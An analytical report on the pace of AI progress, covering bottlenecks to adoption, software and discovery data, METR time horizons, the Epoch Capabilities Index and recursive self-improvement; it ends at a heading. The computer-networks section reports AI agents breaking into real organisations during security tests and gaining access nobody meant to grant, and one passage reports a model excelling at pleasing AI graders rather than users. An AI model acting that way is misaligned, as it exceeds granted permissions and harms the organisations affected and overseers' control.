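Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that more capable AI will be easier to adopt. A company that buys a chatbot has to work out how to use it, but it already knows how to take on a remote employee. If AI could do everything a remote employee does, including learning the company's habits, the company would have much less adapting to do. This argument is strong for office work that one person can do alone, but weaker where a law or a shortage of factories delays adoption.

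Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people are already near the limit of what is possible at some tasks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be surprising if they happened to be close to the limit. AI as Normal Technology replies that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and that experts with simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy that the data allow. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters, count somewhat against the prediction about persuasion. They don't refute it, because participants changed their minds about a policy or gave away part of a £1 bonus, which is hardly acting against their own interests.

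Narayanan and Kapoor accept misuse as one large exception to slow diffusion. They pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that the outcome depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how much society invests in resilience.

### How one slow step limits the whole

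A simple formula shows why speeding up most of a process may not speed up the whole very much. Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction f of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 90 per cent of a process 100 times faster, the process takes 0.1 + 0.009, or 0.109, of its original time, so it runs about 9 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

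| Share of the process that AI accelerates | Speed-up if that share runs 100 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

If research were a single chain of steps, making a century of progress in a decade would require AI to speed up steps that together account for at least 90 per cent of the time research takes today.

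The formula describes how long one project takes, but total output can rise by much more than the speedup on each project. Imagine a medicine that takes three years to design, six to test in people and one to approve. Designing it a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten years to about seven. But if only one candidate in ten now passes its trials, and better design raises that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, even though each trial takes just as long.

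A bottleneck limits the size of the total gain rather than how quickly it arrives. If machines took over 95 per cent of the work in an economy and everybody moved to the remaining 5 per cent, output could rise as much as 20-fold before a shortage of people held it back. At 30 per cent growth a year, that would take more than 11 years. So a decade of explosive growth wouldn't require machines to do all the work, although retraining a whole workforce that quickly would be very hard.

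People can remove some bottlenecks. In 2020, companies overlapped the stages of COVID vaccine trials and began manufacturing before they had the results, so a process that normally takes many years took less than one. This depended more on money and political will than on better reasoning. Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to automate a task to grow once it becomes the bottleneck, because it then holds up the rest of the work.

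Other steps are harder to shorten. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, doctors have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the result. AI might find such a sign, but researchers would still have to check it against patients whose outcomes are known.

Reorganisation can also be slow when nothing physical prevents it. Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Early on, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor, and productivity rose little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, a change that took decades. New firms built around AI might avoid some of that delay, but they would still need customers, licences and equipment.

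### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because developers took up AI early and leave detailed public records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone on an assigned task. The estimates for all the tools combined get smaller with each step towards a finished product:

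| Measure | Level after adopting the tools, relative to no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 per cent rise in commits came with only a 30 per cent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. The same value would rule out a century of progress in a decade if it applied to research equipment. There is no evidence that it does, but the estimate shows that substitution can be weak even in a field with almost no physical constraints.

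Part of the reason may be the quality of the code. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests on one benchmark. Reviewers have more work when there is more code and it still needs the same careful reading.

People also have to use the software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less sharply on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

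These results are strong evidence that output rises much less than activity, but they probably understate the benefits. A release counts as one release even if it contains more improvements, and the data omit software that companies write for their own use. The study also averages over several years in which the tools improved rapidly. Developers who adopted AI may have had bigger plans than those who didn't, which would make the estimates too high, although the two groups followed similar trends beforehand.

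### Has discovery sped up?

If AI were already transforming research, public records should show discoveries arriving faster. In METR's research note *Q* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation. They found a sharp acceleration in security, some in mathematics and no clear change in optimisation.

The security figures are counts of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column shows the full-year figures for 2026 if the rate in the first part of the year continues.

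| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI probably explains much of this rise, but the records don't prove it. Most of the extra disclosures for OpenSSL and cURL mention AI, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's do. People may also be searching harder for flaws because they fear attackers who use AI. Disclosures of serious flaws generally rose less than those of minor ones.

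In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more disclosed vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so the second increase may eventually match the first. If it doesn't, one explanation would be that AI has helped defenders find and repair flaws at least as much as it has helped attackers.

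In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers on the same server don't seem to contain more results each, and that output per author has risen mainly because teams of authors have grown. METR therefore checked long-standing lists of open problems and counted three that people solved with the help of AI in 2026, though one was only half of a two-part question. METR calls this weak evidence of an acceleration. The count leaves out recent work on the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems, which METR's note still lists as open.

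AI has had surprisingly little visible effect on the pace of optimisation, given that programs can check the results automatically and AI has produced individual improvements. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. People found every improvement to the best proven limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices, most recently in 2024. Cunningham and Rush suggest that researchers may have spent less on AI in these areas, that the problems may suit AI less well, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that errors probably remain.

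### Firms and jobs

People don't always use a better model when they have access to one. AI as Normal Technology reported in 2025 that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. Their use rose sharply with GPT-5, which made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. OpenAI has engineers who help customers, such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, fit AI into their work. So a change in the product can remove some delays quickly, but others take work inside each company.

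Employment data show no general collapse in jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan quote the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American economic growth had been about average, that unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. National averages could still hide losses among particular groups of workers.

These figures are evidence against any forecast that AI would have transformed the economy by 2026. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could replace whole workers, because both sides expect modest effects until then. A better test of slow diffusion would be whether firms still take years to change after AI can reliably do a complete job at a lower cost than a person.

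### Computer networks

AI has come closest to acting powerfully on its own in computer networks, where it can work quickly, needs no robots and gets immediate feedback. In an announcement that METR quotes, Anthropic says engineers with no formal security training asked its model Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer, and by the next morning it had produced a working attack program. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. Both accounts come from the AI's developers, and finding a flaw is only one part of attacking a well-defended network.

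AI agents have also broken into real systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents weaken the assumption that AI has only the access and permission that people deliberately give it. The agents gained access that nobody had meant to grant, without needing approval from a customer or regulator. But they were already working on security tasks, on computers that their developers supplied and could switch off. Controlling a factory or an economy would also be much harder than breaking into a network, because an intruder would need equipment and people's cooperation for much longer than a break-in takes.

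## How fast AI capability has risen

People who say that AI is improving fast may mean that the rate is high, that the rate is rising, or that there has been a sudden jump. Suppose a model score goes up by 20 points in a year. If it went up by 20 every earlier year too, the rate is high but steady, and another 20 is a natural guess for next year. If the earlier gains were 5 and then 10, the rate is rising, and next year might bring 40. If the usual gain is 10 and a new training method added the other 10 all at once, next year may bring only 10. A single year's gain is consistent with all three patterns, so it takes several years of measurements to tell them apart.

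### How the scale changes the picture

Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure it. METR estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Its original estimates were about 5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, the three models score 126, 142 and 150.

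| Scale | March 2023 to February 2025 | February to November 2025 | Apparent acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes of time horizon gained per year | 23 | 320 | 14 times |
| Doublings of time horizon per year | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2 times |
| ECI points gained per year | 8 | 11 | 1.4 times |

None of these is a uniquely correct scale. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A straight line in ECI points therefore doesn't prove that ability is growing at a constant rate. Minutes are easier to interpret, but an extra hour is a huge gain for a model that can manage only five minutes of work and a small one for a model that can already work for a week.

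In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd plots the revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The line looks fairly straight despite this acceleration because the chart is logarithmic. Each step up the axis multiplies revenue by the same amount, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line and acceleration can be hard to see.

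Genewein and colleagues also discuss hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nothing physical can double infinitely many times, so this growth has to flatten out eventually, and nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

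### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, combining yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The hardware figure is probably the most reliable, because that trend has lasted six decades. The spending figure covers only about one decade and depends on what companies and their investors choose to do. Multiplied together, the hardware and spending factors give 3.75, close to the observed growth of about fourfold a year in the computation used for the largest training runs.

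The algorithmic factor is the hardest to measure because researchers can't observe it directly. They compare how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same score. The usual starting point is AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Genewein and colleagues say that the computation needed to match it has fallen at about twice the rate of Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware, which they put at threefold a year. But if Moore's law is a 1.5-fold yearly improvement, doubling twice as often gives only 2.25-fold a year. At 2.25-fold, effective compute grows about 8.4-fold a year. At sixfold, the estimate from more recent models, it grows 22.5-fold. After four years, the higher rate gives about 50 times as much effective compute as the lower one.

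Knowing effective compute exactly wouldn't be enough to work out how fast ability grows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability also grows tenfold if the two are proportional, but it rises by only the same amount each year if each equal gain needs ten times as much effective compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues think anything between these is possible. Formulas that relate scores to compute have predicted well over limited ranges, but some have failed.

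### METR's time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person. Its original three groups of tasks ranged from simple steps in software development that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 and 80 per cent time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

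The curve has this form, where t is the task length, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks:

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (h/t)^k

The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon (h) of 289 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points give a shallow curve, with k ≈ 0.58. If the model's chance of success on 289-minute tasks rose from 50 to 60 per cent, and its odds improved by the same factor at every other length, its horizon would double. The model also fails on short tasks more often than it would at a constant failure rate per hour, which would give an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes.

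The measured pace depends heavily on which models the trend includes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, compares the original estimate with trends based on newer models, and the data site Globaia gives METR's trend since 2023. The table's last column starts from 16 hours and uses a 2,000-hour working year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after four more years |
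| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards (original estimate) | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11 months of full-time work |
| 2023 onwards | 129 days | 7-fold | 21 years |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold | 33 years |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold | 520 years |

The trends differ by a factor of more than 500 after four years. The longest horizons also mean little, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes 520 years.

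Progress looks less dramatic at the 80 per cent horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent, but its 80 per cent horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models. Commenters on the forum post suggested that growth in the 80 per cent horizon had sped up while developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3. One pointed out that some METR staff also thought measurement noise had inflated the newest 50 per cent estimates. Later models had longer 80 per cent horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

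METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few hard tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires many tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but with so few tasks, failing three more still lowers a model's success rate on them by about ten percentage points. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* already called the larger set nearly saturated. The longest horizon on Globaia's chart in November 2026 was an April estimate of about 17 hours, so the series provides little information about progress since the spring.

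### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids this problem by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. Epoch AI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and a computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. In its basic form, the relationship is:

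expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose D is 150 and a is 0.2. Models at 140, 150 and 160 should then score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test by using other models that took both of their tests. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, it doesn't assume that ability depends on computing power or task length.

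Epoch AI sets its capability scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. It also reports that METR's time horizons began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

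The acceleration looks real, but its size depends on the starting point. GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that the best score hardly rose for a year. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 11 points a year. If the count starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which scored almost the same as GPT-4, the rise is about 16 points a year.

The newest scores are above the trend. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have been about 168 by then, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Part of the difference may come from the index, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in an earlier edition and scores 152 in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares models. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval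 more than six points wide for Claude Fable 5.

A single high score could reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting rise in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that its progress jumped once, with its model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He says the public models alone would fit that explanation. METR's November 2026 assessment, which included the unreleased models, put Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though Epoch AI's public scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's internal index.

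### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, roughly as the ECI formula predicts. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models would go from 12 to 88 per cent in about 17 months on a benchmark with a = 0.2, and in just under three years on one with a = 0.1. So scores on one benchmark can rise sharply while general ability rises at a constant rate.

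Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than that. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently the model learns to solve them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the lower score came from the benchmark's neutral harness and the higher one from a special harness that rival developers couldn't use.

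The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models, and it still represents a very large rise in six months. The 99.9 per cent figure is useful for judging what a complete product can do, since customers also use a model with software around it. With that harness, GPT-6 Astra took about 52 per cent fewer actions per level than people did. The foundation doesn't regard this as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

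The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has risen from about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025 to 100 per cent now. The test also changed in that time. It launched with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The rise therefore reflects both better models and a better test. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a score of 32 per cent on the corrected version, compared with the current best of 100 per cent, so most of the rise must come from better models.

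The same page shows why one benchmark is a poor guide to general progress. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three weeks before GPT-5.2 and is only three points behind it on the ECI, but it scored 5 per cent on the same mathematics problems. Some tests have also stayed difficult for AI for longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience.

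Safeguards can also affect a model's test score. Anthropic's software blocked some test questions before they reached Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators could count these questions as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them, so two careful groups could report different scores for the same model.

### Extending the trends

The time horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026. It would have to double about 3.3 times to reach a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours. If it doubles every 129 days, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by mid-2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach that point by spring 2028. Reaching 80 per cent success would take another 14 to 23 months if the 80 per cent horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50 per cent one.

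These dates apply to tasks like METR's, which are tidier than most work. The instructions are clear, a program marks the result, and the model doesn't have to deal with colleagues or customers. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* reports that METR rated the "messiness" of its longer tasks on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, which is some reason to expect the trend to carry over to other work. But none of the tasks were very messy, so METR couldn't test whether the trend holds for very messy work. Ability at different kinds of work may also improve at different rates.

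Developers also have strong reasons to train models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. This can produce useful skills, such as programming and mathematics, but it makes scores rise faster than ability at everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high scores. He thinks it can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, but has trouble working out what the user wants. One blogger's survey of opinions is weak evidence, but it fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

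*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: models can saturate these benchmarks without becoming AGI, progress will slow considerably in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. It forecast a slowdown because reinforcement learning had grown quickly from a small base. Making that training ten times larger raises a developer's total compute by only 9 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. The argument is sound, but the ECI shows no sign of a slowdown up to November 2026. Either reinforcement learning still has room to grow or other improvements have compensated for its slower growth.

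Spending is the input most likely to slow by 2030. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, a budget of $10 billion in 2026 would reach about $390 billion by then. If spending stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at present rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, progress would slow from 14 points a year to about 9. The slowdown would probably be somewhat larger, because researchers need more chips to test new algorithms.

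Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They think it equally possible that present methods will reach their limits by then. Extending the trend for a year or two seems reasonable for well-specified tasks, since the main inputs are still growing. Extending it to 2030 would put the ECI at about 230, far above the score of any model tested so far.

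## Whether AI speeds up its own development

Better algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures. People now design those algorithms with a good deal of help from AI. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, progress could keep accelerating even if nobody bought more chips.

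Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, uses the term only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

### From assistance to full automation

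To improve a model, researchers collect data, write training code, build practice tasks, try out changes in small experiments, and decide which changes to use in the next large training run. AI can take over this work by degrees:

1. A person does the research, and AI answers questions or completes code.
2. A person gives AI a defined task, such as programming and running one experiment, and checks the result.
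3. AI plans and carries out whole projects, while people supervise and choose the priorities.
4. AI does everything, including choosing the priorities.

AI can start to speed up its own development long before it fully automates AI research. If one model makes research 20 per cent faster than it would be without AI, the next model arrives sooner, and if that model makes research 40 per cent faster, the one after it arrives sooner still. But if each new model provides only the same 20 per cent speedup, research stays 20 per cent faster instead of continuing to accelerate.

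The speedup from partial automation is also limited. Under the bottleneck formula, research can go at most ten times faster if people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also consider two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Most of the debate is about the software loop, which is the fastest because a new algorithm can run on existing chips straight away.

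### How strong the feedback has to be

Suppose AI does all the research at an AI company that gets no new chips. The company can still improve its software, meaning its algorithms, training data and methods of running models. If better software lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, the company also gets twice as much research done each month. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

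The returns parameter, r, shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far:

software level = constant × (cumulative research input)^r

To double software, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. By then the AI works twice as fast, which gives:

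time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 256 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 71% as long | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 61% as long | under 8 months |

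Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They could take months or millennia, depending almost entirely on whether r is above or below 1. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and can't last, so r must fall as software approaches the best that the chips can run.

Progress can still come in a burst when r is below 1. Suppose software doubles about every seven and a half months, and full automation then multiplies research effort by eight. With r = 0.5, the next doubling takes about a month, and the ones after it take two, four and eight months. Software would improve eightfold in seven months before returning to roughly its old pace.

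To estimate r, researchers divide the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times cumulative research input has doubled over the same period. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, their efficiency has doubled about 1.6 times, so r is 1.6 if research input doubled and 1 if it tripled. The growth of research input is hard to measure because it depends on who counts as a researcher and how much each contributes.

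In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when automation begins, with a median of 1.2. If r is distributed evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58 per cent chance of exceeding 1. They also guessed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. They concluded that there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. They acknowledged that guesswork strongly influenced these results. The range for r allows for both 4,500 years and eight months, so it doesn't tell us much by itself.

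### Harder ideas, experiments and judgement

The measure r already accounts for the fact that ideas get harder to find, which is a common objection. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of researchers needed to keep chips improving has risen 18-fold since the 1970s, which is just over four doublings of research effort. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r for chips was about 5. Chips may be a poor guide to AI software, but they show that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

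The need for experiments is a more serious objection. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. Suppose research input depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling the thinking alone raises research input by only 2^0.5, or 41 per cent. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 it takes 26 per cent longer each time, instead of 11 per cent less, and the feedback dies away. (This assumes that the estimate of 1.2 doesn't already allow for the shortage of experiments.)

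Better software can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because more efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and test more ideas at small scale. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and large-scale tests get bigger as the best models grow.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for limited compute. In their baseline model, researchers and compute can substitute for each other. But when they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, extra researchers were of little use without extra compute. Four companies over a decade provide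 too little data to tell which model is right, so it is still unclear whether limited compute would stop AI from speeding up its own development.

Another objection is that AI may lack research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Taste is hard to train because it may take months to learn whether a research decision was right, and an AI company can't observe how a different decision would have turned out. If people have to keep making these decisions, they will limit how fast the research can go.

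But AI companies have unusually good data for training taste. They have records of thousands of experiments, including the reasons for each one and its results, which they could use to train a model to predict which changes will help. Extra experiments can also make up for poor taste, but only when compute is plentiful, so the objections about taste and compute are stronger together than separately.

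### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that AI won't keep speeding up its own development for long enough to get far beyond human ability. The arguments he disputes include one by the philosopher David Chalmers, that if each generation of AI can design a successor that is better by some fixed proportion, ability will keep growing until something stops it. Thorstad accepts that machines may improve themselves for a while, but he questions why the fiftieth generation should bring the same proportional gain as the first.

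He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that the evidence is against it. Besides bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, he cites physical limits on computing and the tendency of results to grow more slowly than inputs. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential improvement in software would make AI smarter only at a roughly linear rate.

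This is a good reason to doubt that feedback alone would carry AI to the limits of physics, but it is a weaker objection to shorter bursts. Three years of progress at recent rates is roughly ten doublings of effective compute, so compressing it into one year doesn't require growth to continue for fifty generations. The comparison with chess also depends on the scale used. A steady rise in chess rating takes a program from losing to amateurs to beating every person alive, and the feedback loop depends mainly on how much research AI can do, however we measure its intelligence.

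### What developers report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far it has automated its own research. It said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI is aiming for a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

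In a comment that Zvi quotes, Todd extrapolated the share of work that Claude leads and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, which seems unlikely if Anthropic began with the easiest projects.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster research has become. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated this from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. A simple calculation of this kind gives a similar answer. If code accounts for a third of the value of research inputs, and a 1 per cent increase in code raises research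 output by a third of a per cent, then eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice, the research output.

Kwa assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. In a study by Demirer and colleagues, software developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases, which is a reason for caution.

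The estimates that researchers give of their own productivity vary enormously:

| Estimate | Who or what it covers | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's survey of early-2026 AI | 349 technical workers, rating the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times (median) |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post from early 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.4 times, rising to 1.6 |
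| Anthropic's claim about its model Mythos | Its employees | 4 times |
| Informal Slack polls in October 2026 | Anthropic staff using its best internal model | about 12 times |

Estimates of the speed-up differ partly because people are answering different questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests reading the fourfold claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present AI tools and having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a speed-up that large very unlikely. People who report much higher figures may be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI. For example, someone who makes twelve charts in the time one used to take may feel twelve times as productive, even though without AI they would have made only the chart that mattered.

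METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its February risk report. It found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

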